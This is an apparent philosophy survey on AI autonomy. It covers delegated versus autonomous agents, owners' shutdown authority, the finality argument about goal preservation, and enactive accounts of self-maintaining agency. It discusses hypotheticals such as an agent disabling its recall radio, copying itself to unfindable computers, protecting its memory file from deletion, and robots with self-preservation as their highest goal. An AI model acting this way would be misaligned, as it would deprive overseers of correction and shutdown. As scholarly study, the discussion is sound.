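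A driverless car is therefore delegated whenever its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however well it drives. A thermostat also has a mandate, since the person who sets the temperature gives it a job and can change that job. Ferreira classes it as a "delegated system" because he thinks it is too simple to be an agent. For example, it can't judge how much a situation matters.

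Ferreira's "autonomous" is close to freedom from a principal and has little to do with goal autonomy. Suppose a founder sets up an agent to maintain a public archive and then gives up all right to instruct it. A foundation keeps the agent's server running but has no right to instruct it either. The agent is autonomous on Ferreira's definition, although its goal came entirely from the founder. Now suppose a company's research assistant begins to study beetles for their own sake, a final goal that nobody gave it. The assistant is still delegated, because the company can still direct it.

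Under Ferreira's definition, the founder's signature could make a machine autonomous without changing anything inside it. Political autonomy works the same way. A Greek city could lose its autonomy by submitting to a foreign power, even if its citizens and their wishes stayed the same. The definition is harder to accept for someone who, like Smithers, wants "autonomous" to describe how an agent arrives at its rules.

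The owner raises more difficulty. Ferreira separates the *principal*, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the *owner*, who keeps it running and can shut it down. These can be different parties, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer who holds the mandate. He wants every agent, including autonomous ones, to have an identifiable owner who can shut it down in a way the agent can't bypass. In his scheme, the foundation could switch off the archive agent without having been its principal.

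That leaves the agent with less freedom than "autonomous" suggests. The foundation could threaten to shut the agent down unless certain documents were removed from the archive, which would in effect be an instruction. By Ferreira's test, an owner who records goals for an agent and keeps the authority to revoke them is a principal. An owner can therefore become a principal whenever she likes unless a law or contract forbids it, so freeing an agent from any principal would require limiting its owner as well.

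Ferreira's main example of an existing autonomous system is also doubtful. He says a program that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous because it has its own goals and answers to nobody. But its developers chose the game, set the reward for winning and can change either. Ferreira could reply that the program doesn't play on their behalf. Yet if a laboratory runs it to get a stronger player, it is hard to see why that isn't a task.

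Full autonomy is still possible on this view, because people could give up their authority over an agent and bar its owner from directing it, whether or not they should.

### Authority that nobody can enforce

A principal with the right to stop a machine can do so only if they know there is a reason to intervene, can get an order to the machine in time, and have some means of making the order effective. Wiener's factory owner learned too late that he should intervene, and a taxi company with a dead radio link can't get its order through.

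OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the document, may accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it, and can't cover every situation. A model may also produce the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then act differently in unfamiliar situations. The chain of command therefore describes whose instructions should take priority, and only tests and experience can show how far a model follows it.

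Ferreira's remedy is to keep enforcement outside the part of the system that learns. At the shop, the payment software could reject any refund above £50, whatever the model produced. This would block the £80 refund but allow the two £40 refunds. The shop could add a limit per order, but a determined customer might then look for another gap. Outside controls can enforce a principal's wishes only where someone has written them down exactly. Otherwise, the principal depends on how the model interprets them.

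Enforcement can also fail when one agent hands work to another. If the service agent shares its login with the agent that books collections, the second agent can do whatever the login allows, even if its instructions permit much less. Ferreira lists as an unsolved problem how to provide guarantees that hold along a whole chain of agents. Outsiders also have little evidence for judging whether the limits work. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 index of 30 deployed agents in which 25 had disclosed no internal safety evaluation and 23 had no third-party testing, though they note that companies may test without saying so.

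These failures expose an ambiguity in Ferreira's definition. A mandate is something the principal "can revoke", and this could mean that she is entitled to revoke it or that she is able to. The two come apart in the case of a driverless taxi:

| | Someone is able to stop it | Nobody is able to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone has authority over it** | A taxi in normal service | A taxi whose recall signal doesn't get through |
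| **Nobody has authority over it** | An ownerless taxi that a passer-by could unplug | An ownerless taxi that nobody can reach |

If revoking authority requires the ability to do so, a taxi becomes autonomous when its radio breaks and delegated again when somebody repairs it. Worse, an agent could make itself autonomous by disabling its own radio. It is better to read revoking as requiring only entitlement. This also fits the rest of Ferreira's account, which treats an act beyond an agent's authority as a violation rather than a change of status. But on that reading, a system can be "delegated" even if nobody can control it. A taxi that ignores its recall is as delegated as one in normal service, even though it is unsafe.

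The entitlement reading also becomes strained when the loss of control is permanent. Suppose an agent has copied itself to computers that its company can't find, and has run there for twenty years. The company still has the right to recall it, much as a government may claim a province that has ruled itself for a century. Ferreira's definition would count the agent as delegated as long as the company maintained its claim, even if the claim no longer affected what the agent did.

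## The view that an AI could come to choose its own final goals

An agent that has a principal could still, in theory, reject the goal its principal gave it and adopt another for its own sake. This would be goal autonomy. Totschnig (2020) calls this ability to decide one's own goal "full autonomy" in *Fully Autonomous AI*, an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. He argues that a future AI could have it, though he doesn't claim that anyone could build such an AI today.

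Totschnig argued against the prevailing view among writers on the long-term risks of AI, including the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. They hold that a rational agent won't change its final goal, because it would judge the change by the goal it already has. Totschnig calls this the finality argument.

### The finality argument

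Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason now to prevent anyone, including itself, from changing them. This applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will constantly replace its instrumental goals as it learns.

The usual example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined such a machine becoming far more capable than people and turning the whole universe into paper clips. Suppose an early version of it considers rewriting its own code so that it will want to make postage stamps instead. It expects these results:

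| The agent's choice | Paper clips | Stamps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the present goal | 1,000 | 0 |
| Adopt the stamp goal | 10 | 5,000 |

The agent still wants paper clips when it decides, so it compares 1,000 paper clips with 10 and keeps its goal. It assigns no value to stamps, so even five million of them wouldn't change its decision. Telling it that stamps are more worthwhile wouldn't either, because it measures worth only by the number of paper clips.

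In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues state the argument mathematically and look for situations where it fails. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, so that an agent can rank outcomes. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless only if the agent foresees the effects of the modification and judges them by its current utility function. An agent that judged the future by whatever utility function it would have by then would switch from valuing paper clips to valuing stamps if it could get 5,000 stamps but only 1,000 paper clips. It might do even better by adopting a trivially easy goal. An agent that didn't foresee the effects might switch by accident.

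In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal, even when the agent foresees the effects of losing it. By rationality they mean taking effective means to one's goals. An agent that stops wanting to make paper clips pursues that goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards, so it never neglects a goal it has. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper answers with a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, but she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants to paint the wall and is choosing something that will prevent it. Southan argues elsewhere in the discussion that an agent can foresee such a failure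 and treat it as irrelevant, since it won't have the goal by then.

The failure is relevant if Marian wants the wall to be blue, since a half-painted wall leaves that wish unfulfilled whatever she wants tomorrow, but not if she only wants to paint for as long as she feels like painting. The finality argument is about agents that want some outcome in the world, as the paper clip machine does, and the critic seems right about them. Southan also says the paper claims only that AIs wouldn't be irrational if they changed their goals, not that they will change them.

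However, even a perfectly rational paper clip machine would sometimes change its goal. Bostrom describes an agent that can't make deals because nobody trusts it. If others can inspect its goals, it may benefit from adopting keeping its promises as a final goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a more powerful AI that gives the machine an ultimatum. If the machine adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its goal, the other AI will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. If it refuses, the other AI will destroy the machine and every paper clip it comes across. The machine rewrites its goal because accepting would result in more paper clips.

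So "never" is too strong. The machine has revised its final goal in a literal sense, but it gave up the old goal for the sake of that same goal, and another agent picked the new one. It hasn't come to believe that ecosystems matter more than paper clips. Totschnig is interested in agents that revise their goals because they have changed their minds about what is worth doing.

### What counts as a paper clip

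People who have devoted their lives to a political cause sometimes give it up and dedicate themselves to their families. Totschnig considers whether this shows that machines could also change their final goals, but he grants that his opponents have a plausible answer. They say that evolution left humans with a jumble of competing motives and no single final goal, whereas engineers can give a machine a well-defined one. He also grants some force to Bostrom's warning that an AI needn't share people's sense of which goals are absurd.

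Totschnig mainly objects to the assumption that an agent's goals are separate from its beliefs. He argues that an agent understands its goal through its picture of the world, so the goal's meaning can change as that picture changes. He takes an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, in which a machine that makes paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it together. It is then unclear whether the objects it makes are still paper clips.

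The machine's choice can depend on whether a paper clip has to be usable or only has to have the right shape. Suppose one plan consumes all the paper and people and produces 1,000 objects of the right shape, while another spares them and produces 400. If only shape matters, the machine chooses the first plan. If a paper clip has to be usable, the first plan scores 0 because no paper or people are left, and the machine chooses the second.

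Petersen suggested that designers might avoid the problem by specifying an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes. Totschnig thinks this only postpones it. Technical terms depend on other technical terms, as the definition of a metre depends on "light", "vacuum" and "second", and all of them depend on scientific theories that could turn out to be wrong. For example, chemists once believed that burning things gave off phlogiston, which doesn't exist. If an old contract required an engineer to remove the phlogiston from a warehouse, he could report that the job is impossible or try to work out what the contract's writers would have wanted if they had known better. Totschnig compares this with the long dispute over how to interpret political constitutions.

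Totschnig's opponents can reply that the goal stays the same in name. He answers that nobody can predict how a superhuman AI will understand the world, or therefore what it will take its goal to mean. He concludes that an AI that reinterprets its goal as it learns is, for all practical purposes, fully autonomous.

This view goes too far, because an agent can be unpredictable without choosing anything. Turing's programs surprised him while doing exactly what he had told them. A machine that discovers that "paper clip" has always meant something usable has learned more about the goal it already had. Similarly, a driver who learns that the street she is looking for has a new name still goes to the same place.

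Totschnig has a better case where the facts and the ordinary meaning of the words leave open how to interpret a goal, as they may with phlogiston. If the machine picks the interpretation that best serves something it considers worthwhile, it makes a choice, but it must already have had another value to guide it. If a quirk of its training settles the question, its goal changes without the machine choosing it.

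A machine might also learn what people mean by "paper clip" and carry on as before if its engineers had stored the goal as a fixed test that counts objects with certain measurements. It would predict that switching to counting by usefulness would lead it to make fewer such objects, so the finality argument gives it a reason to keep the test. In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig's article, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) finds it hard to imagine anything both superintelligent and so rigid, but adds that this doesn't prove that no such machine could exist.

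### Whether a goal needs a justification

Totschnig regards his other argument as incontrovertible. He argues that a general intelligence would understand the world broadly, including its own construction and history. It would also understand that a goal has force only because of some value or principle the goal is meant to serve. It would therefore pursue a goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of the values it recognised.

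Totschnig expects a general AI to examine even its highest goal the way an office assistant thinks about ordering paper clips. She knows that they are for holding papers together, and she would stop ordering them if the office stopped using paper. Which values the AI would recognise depends on where values come from. Totschnig considers four answers (the objective world, reason, evolution and the agent's own will) and expects the AI to change its original goal whichever answer is right. He thinks people, too, sometimes reorient their lives because they have come to a different view of the source of value.

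But knowing that goals need grounds is different from caring whether one's own goal has any. A historian can know what a medieval code of chivalry required without feeling bound by it. Häggström makes a similar point against the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argued that a superintelligence could reason about ethics and would therefore see that it shouldn't kill everyone to achieve its goal. He accepts that it could reason about ethics, and that it might correctly conclude that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. But since it cares only about its goal, it would have no reason to care about them.

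Häggström thinks moral knowledge could change the machine's goal only if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels any such agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Bostrom adds that even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else it needs to fully understand them.

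Totschnig could reply that he doesn't rely on objective moral truths, because he expects the AI to revise its goal even if values come from its own will. But a paper clip machine's will might contain only a desire for paper clips, and then looking there for values would just confirm its goal.

Totschnig's claim that every goal depends on a higher value raises another difficulty. If the higher value also needs a basis, the search for justification never ends. If it doesn't, an agent can seek some things without further justification, and he would have to explain why paper clips couldn't be among them. The office assistant isn't a good model here because paper clips were only an instrumental goal for her.

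Häggström's defence of the finality argument is weak because it makes the argument true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a machine with the goal of maximising paper clips couldn't realise that preserving ecosystems is a better goal and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been something like making paper clips until a worthier goal came along. By this reasoning, no agent could change its final goal after reflecting on what is worthwhile, because the change would prove that the goal hadn't been final. The argument therefore can't be used to predict whether the AI systems that people build will look for worthier goals. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

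An AI that already cares whether its goals are justified could therefore revise them much as Totschnig describes, but he hasn't shown that every general intelligence would care. Pär Segerdahl, writing on the Ethics Blog (2022), agrees with him that a goal such as driving a passenger safely loses its meaning outside road traffic. But Segerdahl suspects that Totschnig, who criticised others for imagining future AI as an extension of today's machines, models it on human beings instead. Totschnig acknowledges that this is hard to avoid. Human intelligence is the only general intelligence anyone knows, so it is difficult to tell which of its features every general intelligence would share.

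He also concedes that the systems of 2020 seemed to support the finality argument. Their makers chose their goals arbitrarily, and the goals didn't change while the systems were running. Engineers could have programmed a self-driving car to knock over stop signs or burn its fuel as fast as possible. Totschnig attributes this to how narrow such systems are, since a car that can learn only about road traffic can't learn anything that would cast doubt on its goal. This explanation fits large language models less well. Many of them, like the car, learn nothing permanent while in use, but their training text covers a vast range of subjects, including ethics. Researchers have begun to test what agents built on these models do when allowed to choose their own tasks.

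Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper clip machine is unfounded, and that the hope of a superhuman AI under human control is unfounded too. His arguments support the second conclusion better. If an AI *might* revise its goals, nobody can count on it to serve people for ever. But to dismiss the fear, he would have to show that every sufficiently capable AI *would* abandon a goal like making paper clips.

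An AI that did abandon such a goal wouldn't necessarily be safe, either. Häggström recalls that Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, discussed the possibility that pleasure is the only thing that objectively matters. If that were true, a superintelligence that acted on it would have reason to convert all the matter it could, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure.

### Imperfect agents and fixed goals

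Dennis agrees with Totschnig that AI systems could change their goals, but for a different reason. The finality argument assumes an agent that predicts accurately and always picks the option with the highest expected score. Dennis points out that no agent can predict perfectly, because a perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world itself. Suppose the paper clip machine installs a software update that it expects to raise its output from 1,000 to 1,200 without affecting its goal, but the update changes its goal to making stamps. The machine's decision caused the change, but it didn't choose the new goal, because it didn't foresee that the update would have this effect.

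Dennis also describes agents that might change their goals deliberately. One that is short of time may settle for an option that is good enough, and one designed to handle risk may prefer a small, safe gain to a large, uncertain one. Suppose the 1,000 paper clips are only an average. If the machine keeps its goal, it has a 1% chance of making 100,000 paper clips and a 99% chance of making none, while adopting the stamp goal guarantees 10 paper clips. A very cautious machine might take the 10 and knowingly give up its goal. Like the machine that accepted the ultimatum, it is still comparing numbers of paper clips and hasn't decided that stamps are better.

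Not every AI system tries to maximise something. In AI planning, a goal is usually a state of affairs that the system either achieves or doesn't, such as having *enough* paper clips. The system can then move on to another goal, and it needn't have a final goal above them all. But according to Dennis, the field has no widely agreed method for such a system to add new goals of its own. A modest target doesn't guarantee that a machine will stop, either. Bostrom points out that a machine built to make 32 paper clips might keep checking for ever that there are 32, as long as each check made success slightly more certain and no other action was more useful to its goal.

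Dennis challenges Totschnig most directly on the meaning of "fully autonomous". A system with the unchanging goal of serving humanity might make paper clips until there are enough, then vaccines, then bridges. She expects Totschnig to say that this system isn't fully autonomous, because its final goal never changes. Many other people would call it fully autonomous because it behaves so flexibly, and she doesn't think philosophers have settled who is right.

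If the system could not revise its highest goal, it would have operational autonomy over a great deal of work but no goal autonomy. Making paper clips, vaccines and bridges would all be instrumental goals. But an agent may be able to change a goal even if it never does. A doctor who wants to heal people all her life has as much goal autonomy as one who gives up medicine for music, as long as she could have changed course if she had found a good reason to.

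Dennis also questions whether an AI that uses values to choose its goals must be beyond human control. Researchers have designed an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, which can veto a choice of target under the laws of war. Such systems mostly use values to rule options out, but she sees no reason in principle why values couldn't also lead a system to adopt new goals. If people could specify those values accurately and impose them on an AI, it might be both friendly and fully autonomous. Totschnig expects an AI to find its own values, so its makers couldn't guarantee what they would be. If the makers did fix the values permanently, he could reply that these were the AI's real final goals and that it hadn't chosen them. Whether an agent can make goals its own when someone else set them is a separate dispute.

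### Whether a truly autonomous machine would be ethical

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, argue that an AI able to choose its own principles would have to choose ethical ones. The two business ethicists draw on Kant and think that AI researchers confuse autonomy with mere independence. In their view, a child who says that 2 + 2 = 5 and defends this as his autonomous choice has misunderstood autonomy, and so has a student who says it is her autonomous choice to regard harming innocent people as ethical.

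They argue that an action is autonomous only if the agent's reasons can explain it, and that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent. They claim that ethical principles are conditions that reasons must meet to be coherent, so an autonomous action can't be unethical. A mosquito's bite isn't an action, because only chemistry and biology explain it. When someone holds her breath to stop her hiccups, her nerves cause the behaviour, but her reasons explain it too. A machine's behaviour could likewise have both kinds of explanation.

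Hooker and Kim's argument depends on what they mean by coherence. They hold that if certain reasons justify an action for one agent, the same reasons justify it for every agent to whom they apply. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren on routine trips just to save time. If every ambulance driver did so, other drivers would ignore sirens, and saving time would no longer be a reason to use them. Hooker and Kim derive a duty to respect other agents' plans in a similar way. If my reasons justify interfering with your plans, the same reasons could justify you in interfering with mine, and I would be deciding not to do what I have decided to do.

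The paper clip machine seems to pass both tests. Suppose its rule is to dismantle anything whenever that would produce more paper clips. If every agent with this aim followed the rule, there would be more paper clips, so the rule doesn't defeat itself. The rule would also allow another agent to dismantle the machine, but that fits the machine's own plan, which is to keep running only while that produces the most paper clips. Hooker and Kim themselves say that stopping someone isn't a violation when it fits the conditions of her own plan. Their example is a robot that pulls a pedestrian out of the path of a car, when she had planned to cross only if no car was coming.

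The machine would still violate their principle by wrecking other people's plans. But their argument for that principle relies on a contradiction in the offender's own reasoning, and the machine's reasoning doesn't appear to contain one.

Even if Hooker and Kim's argument worked, it would show only that an unethical machine isn't autonomous in their sense, and such a machine could still do harm. They recognise this, and they want lawmakers to make sure that machines independent of human control are also autonomous in that sense. They expect this to be extremely difficult. They regard a neural network's output as a cause of the machine's behaviour rather than a reason for it, so the machine would also have to supply reasons and work out what would happen if everyone acted on them. They think engineers may manage this only in limited areas such as driving or household chores, and they don't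 claim that anyone should try.

Their account does not seem to require a machine to choose its final goals. An ambulance that tested all its plans for coherence could be truly autonomous in their sense even if its makers had given it the goal of getting patients to hospital.

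## The view that only self-maintaining beings have goals of their own

Totschnig and his critics disagree about whether a paper clip machine could give up its goal, but they all assume that it has one. Some biologists and philosophers doubt this. They hold that a thing has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends on what it does. An animal that finds no food dies, so finding food matters to it. A machine that makes no paper clips can stand idle for years and still work when someone switches it on. Many who hold this view belong to the enactive school of philosophy, which treats perception and thought as things that living bodies do in the course of staying alive.

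### A cell that makes its own parts

The view took its modern form in the 1970s, when the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that produce themselves, a process they called *autopoiesis*. In a bacterium, chemical reactions turn food into new parts. Some of these parts go into the membrane around the cell, and others are enzymes, which speed up the reactions. The membrane would decay without these reactions, and it keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue.

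Varela gave a broader definition of autonomy in his 1979 book *Principles of Biological Autonomy*. As Froese and colleagues quote it, a system is autonomous if its processes depend on one another to arise and continue, and if together they make the system a recognisable unit. This is nearly the definition of autopoiesis, but it doesn't require the processes to build and break down physical material, so it could cover things that aren't alive. The "law" that such a system gives itself is whatever it has to do to stay in existence. The system maintains itself but doesn't create itself; a bacterium, for example, comes from an earlier one that divided.

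Froese and colleagues call this *constitutive autonomy*, because the system's own activity makes it a distinct thing. They contrast it with *behavioural autonomy*, the capacity to interact with the world in a stable or flexible way, which a system can have even if a designer decided where it begins and ends. A driverless taxi has a good deal of behavioural autonomy but no constitutive autonomy, because driving doesn't produce or repair any part of the car. Froese and colleagues object that behavioural autonomy is so easy to attribute that the word may lose its meaning, and that constitutive autonomy in practice applies to little besides organisms. They suggest treating the two as separate dimensions for comparing systems.

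### Three conditions for being an agent

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) proposed three conditions that a system must meet to act, rather than merely have things happen to it. They call these individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A gas in a bottle doesn't, because the bottle holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer are a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues take from the philosopher Hans Jonas the idea that an organism has an identity of its own, whereas an artefact has only the identity people give it. If every individual needed an observer to pick it out, the observer, who is also an individual, would need another observer, and so on without end.

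*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is a source of what happens between it and its surroundings. When a mother cat warms her kitten, the kitten benefits, but the mother is the one acting. Being a source is harder to define exactly. It can't just mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind supplies most of the energy. Statistical measures of who influences whom don't always help either, because a woman diving off a cliff and a woman falling off it look almost the same on the way down.

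Barandiaran and colleagues' solution is that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. Let *S* be the state of the agent, *E* the state of its environment, and *Q* the conditions that govern how they affect each other, such as whether the diver has ground under her feet. Then

d*S*/d*t* = *F*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

d*E*/d*t* = *G*<sub>*Q*</sub>(*S*, *E*)

These two equations are symmetrical, as each side changes in a way that depends on both. The asymmetry comes from a third:

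Δ*p* = *H*<sub>*T*</sub>(*S*)

*p* is one of the conditions in *Q*, and *T* is a limited period during which the agent's own state changes *p*. The diver's muscles carry her over the edge, and then gravity pulls her down. If a gust of wind had blown her off, the change in *p* would have come from outside her.

*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease start in the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any of the person's norms. A planet can't fail in this sense, because it always follows the law of gravity. A bacterium can fail to find food, and Barandiaran and colleagues trace the standard it fails by to its precariousness. The cell would fall apart if it stopped working, so there is something it ought to do, regardless of any observer.

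### The bacterium and the charger

Their clearest example of an agent is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. It propels itself with rotating threads called flagella, and changes how often they reverse direction, which tends to keep it going when the sugar concentration is rising. A robot vacuum cleaner behaves similarly when it stops work at 20% battery and follows an infrared beacon to its charger. Both detect something relevant to their energy supply, follow a signal and end up where they can get more energy.

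If the bacterium fails to get food, it can no longer replace its enzymes or mend its membrane, and it soon falls apart. If the robot fails to reach its charger, it stops in the hallway with its wheels, chips and program intact, and works as before once somebody carries it there. Its trips to the charger never made any of those parts. In 1974, Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe called such machines "by constitution non-autonomous", because their existence as units does not depend on how they operate.

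On this view, therefore, people assigned the robot its need for power. Its engineers chose the 20% threshold, and its owner wanted clean floors and therefore a charged battery. If the engineers had programmed it to run until the battery was flat, the robot would be less useful but wouldn't be failing by any standard of its own. If a biologist altered a bacterium to swim away from sugar, it would starve, and on this view that would be a failure for the bacterium itself.

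The bacterium didn't choose its need for sugar either, and can't give it up, so owning a goal is different from goal autonomy. The philosopher Pim Haselager used this difference in *Robotics, philosophy and the problems of autonomy* (2005) to propose a standard between the engineers' idea of autonomy and the philosophers'. Under this standard, a robot owns a goal if the goal arises from its body and control system working together to keep its internal condition stable. According to a 2007 summary on the Institutional Robotics blog, a robot that regulates its own energy therefore owns that goal "in some way", even though it can't ignore it. Haselager also thought that a robot would gain autonomy if its designers let its behaviour, and preferably its body too, evolve through repeated selection.

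Even people who tie goals to self-maintenance disagree about whether the charging robot has goals of its own. Suppose a flat battery would erase everything the robot had learned. It would then have something to lose, so it would seem to come closer to meeting Haselager's standard. It would still fail Varela's, because charging preserves the memory but doesn't produce any of the machinery.

Having something to lose can't be enough by itself. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it and goes out if the wax runs out, yet few people would say that a flame ought to keep burning. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a flame does nothing to adjust to its situation, whereas their full definition requires an agent to regulate its interactions with the world in ways that help maintain the agent. But the robot with the fragile memory does this too. To exclude it, they have to rely on their individuality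 requirement and say that the robot counts as one thing that could be lost only because an observer finds it convenient to treat it as one. That is reasonable for a desk and a lamp considered together, but less obvious for a machine that tracks its own charge, position and damage.

### Machines that look after themselves

Varela's account doesn't require living systems to have a natural origin. He wrote that if his description of them was right, people could make them "at will", at least in principle. Chemists have been trying to build models of cellular life in the laboratory since the early 1990s. If they assembled a cell that kept itself going, then on this view its goals would be its own, even though people had made it. The view therefore doesn't support Samuel's claim that whatever a machine seeks comes from its programmer. Researchers disagree about whether a cell simulated in software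 could ever maintain itself, or would only depict a cell that does.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, the neuroscientists Man and Damasio (2019) propose building robots that have something at stake. They complain that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Their robots would maintain homeostasis, as a body does when it keeps its temperature and chemistry within liveable limits, and would have self-preservation as their highest goal.

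Soft materials would make such a robot vulnerable. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that paper cuts wouldn't harm a metal robot, but a soft one with sensors in its skin could detect a cut that threatened its insides and start a repair. Neural networks would connect these internal signals with what the robot sees and hears, so it could learn which situations are dangerous. Man and Damasio think the signals could work like feelings, and that the robot's basic goals would be "organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

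A follower of Varela could object that engineers who write a program to seal cuts have assigned the robot the need to seal them. The objection is weaker if sealing one cut keeps the robot able to seal the next, because the robot then helps to maintain its own boundary. Somebody would have to supply the polymer, but a bacterium also takes its materials from outside. Varela insisted that a system either is autopoietic or isn't. The philosopher Mark Bickhard, whom Froese and colleagues cite, allows degrees of autonomy according to how much a system contributes to its own persistence. Bickhard's account seems the better way to describe a robot that mends its skin but can't make a battery.

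Such a robot might also be harder to control than a paper clip machine. The paper clip machine would give up its survival for enough paper clips, but if survival is a machine's final goal, nobody can offer it anything in exchange. Man and Damasio doubt that their robots would be dangerous if an "obligatory link" tied the robots' feelings to those of others. But engineers would have to install that link, which would make it one of the extrinsically designed values that the robots were supposed to do without.

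### Language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) assessed large language models against the three conditions from 2009. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts that language models lack autonomy in the enactive sense. It reports Barandiaran and Almendros's argument that these models don't make themselves into individuals and so have no "for-itself", Jonas's term for a being whose own existence concerns it.

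A trained AI model might not count as self-maintaining. It is a large file of numbers, which is kept in existence by the company that stores it and pays for the electricity, not by anything the model writes in a conversation. The company might withdraw a model that gave bad answers, but a stored copy would stay intact without doing anything.

An AI agent has more continuity than a bare model because the software around the model can keep notes and feed them back to it. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, argue that even with memory and tools such agents remain "stateless" at bottom, and that this and other defects undermine their identity and persistence over time. If one model runs a thousand agents, each with its own notes, there may be no fact about whether this is one individual or a thousand until somebody decides how to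 count. Perrier and Bennett want people to measure properties such as continuity before, during and after deployment. Such measurement makes sense only if agents can have these properties to different degrees, which again fits Bickhard's view better than Varela's.

On norms, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that language models learn by imitating human text and can't evaluate their own outputs without external signals. It gives more credit to reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, because the system then has a continuing, graded measure of success. But relying on external signals can't be decisive, since an engineer also has to load a bridge to find out whether it holds. The important question for this view is where the standard of success comes from, and in reinforcement learning people usually choose the reward.

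The breadth of the 2009 definition poses a more serious difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the processes in a self-maintaining network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama locate goals and errors in how learned patterns of perceiving and moving fit together. They discuss a well-known mistake in which a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place watches someone hide it in another, but still reaches for the first. The mistake doesn't threaten the baby's survival, but Barandiaran and Rama count it as a failure by the baby's own norms because its patterns of looking and reaching no longer fit together.

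If a habit can have norms, it is hard to exclude software in principle. An agent could read its notes at the start of each session and, because of what they say, write similar notes at the end and protect the file from deletion. This pattern would end if either the reading or the writing stopped. It doesn't create the model or the computer it depends on, just as a smoker's habit doesn't create the smoker's brain. Someone who accepts that the habit has norms but denies that the software does needs another reason, perhaps that the habit belongs to a living body. That would bring back the restriction to life that the 2009 definition was meant to avoid.

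### Goals without metabolism

A critic can also accept everything these authors say about bacteria and deny that it matters much for AI. Wiener's war machine doesn't metabolise, and its objective came from people, but it could still destroy a country. To predict what such a machine will do, one needs to know which outcomes its software favours and what means it has, which is a separate question from whether it has anything to lose. Wheeler suggests that self-driving cars and autonomous weapons may be a more pressing concern than a superintelligence with goals of its own. *Incorporating Machine-Others* also warns against ignoring the possibility that conversations with a language model reduce the user's autonomy, even though the model has no autonomy to gain or lose.

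The view explains what makes a goal an agent's own, so its defenders can accept that a goal that comes from someone else can guide behaviour just as effectively. The view may still bear on whether anything can go well or badly *for* a machine. But it doesn't imply that a machine will stop once people no longer want anything from it. A robot vacuum whose owner has died, for example, will keep cleaning the empty house on schedule until something breaks.

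## Whether having been made by others rules out self-direction

If chemists built a living cell, people who tie goals to self-maintenance would accept that the cell's goals were its own. Other philosophers think having a maker is itself an obstacle to self-direction. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that even a robot with every capacity people usually require of a moral agent would lack autonomy because it was engineered.

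People often argue more simply that a machine can't direct itself because others made it and gave it its first goals. Directing itself would mean having goal autonomy, which Samuel's similar argument failed to rule out. The same reasoning would also cast doubt on whether people can direct themselves, since they don't choose the wants they begin life with either.

### Strawson's Basic Argument

The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts a conclusion of this kind about everyone. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, argues that nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do, because nobody made themselves. His Basic Argument runs roughly as follows:

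1. When someone acts for a reason, what she does depends on how she is mentally, including what she values.
2. To be truly responsible for the act, she must therefore be truly responsible for how she is, at least in some mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for how she is, she must have consciously chosen to be that way, and succeeded.
4. She could make such a choice only if she already had some principles of choice, P1, such as values or preferences.
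5. To be truly responsible for the result, she must also have chosen P1.
6. She could have chosen P1 only by using earlier principles, P2, which she must also have chosen, and so on.
7. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for what they do.

Strawson imagines someone who is on her way to buy a cake with her last ten-pound note when she meets a person collecting for Oxfam. Suppose she gives the money away because she cares more about strangers than about cake. Perhaps she made herself generous, by deciding at twenty to give something every week until it became a habit. But she decided this because she already admired generous people, and she had picked up that admiration from her grandmother.

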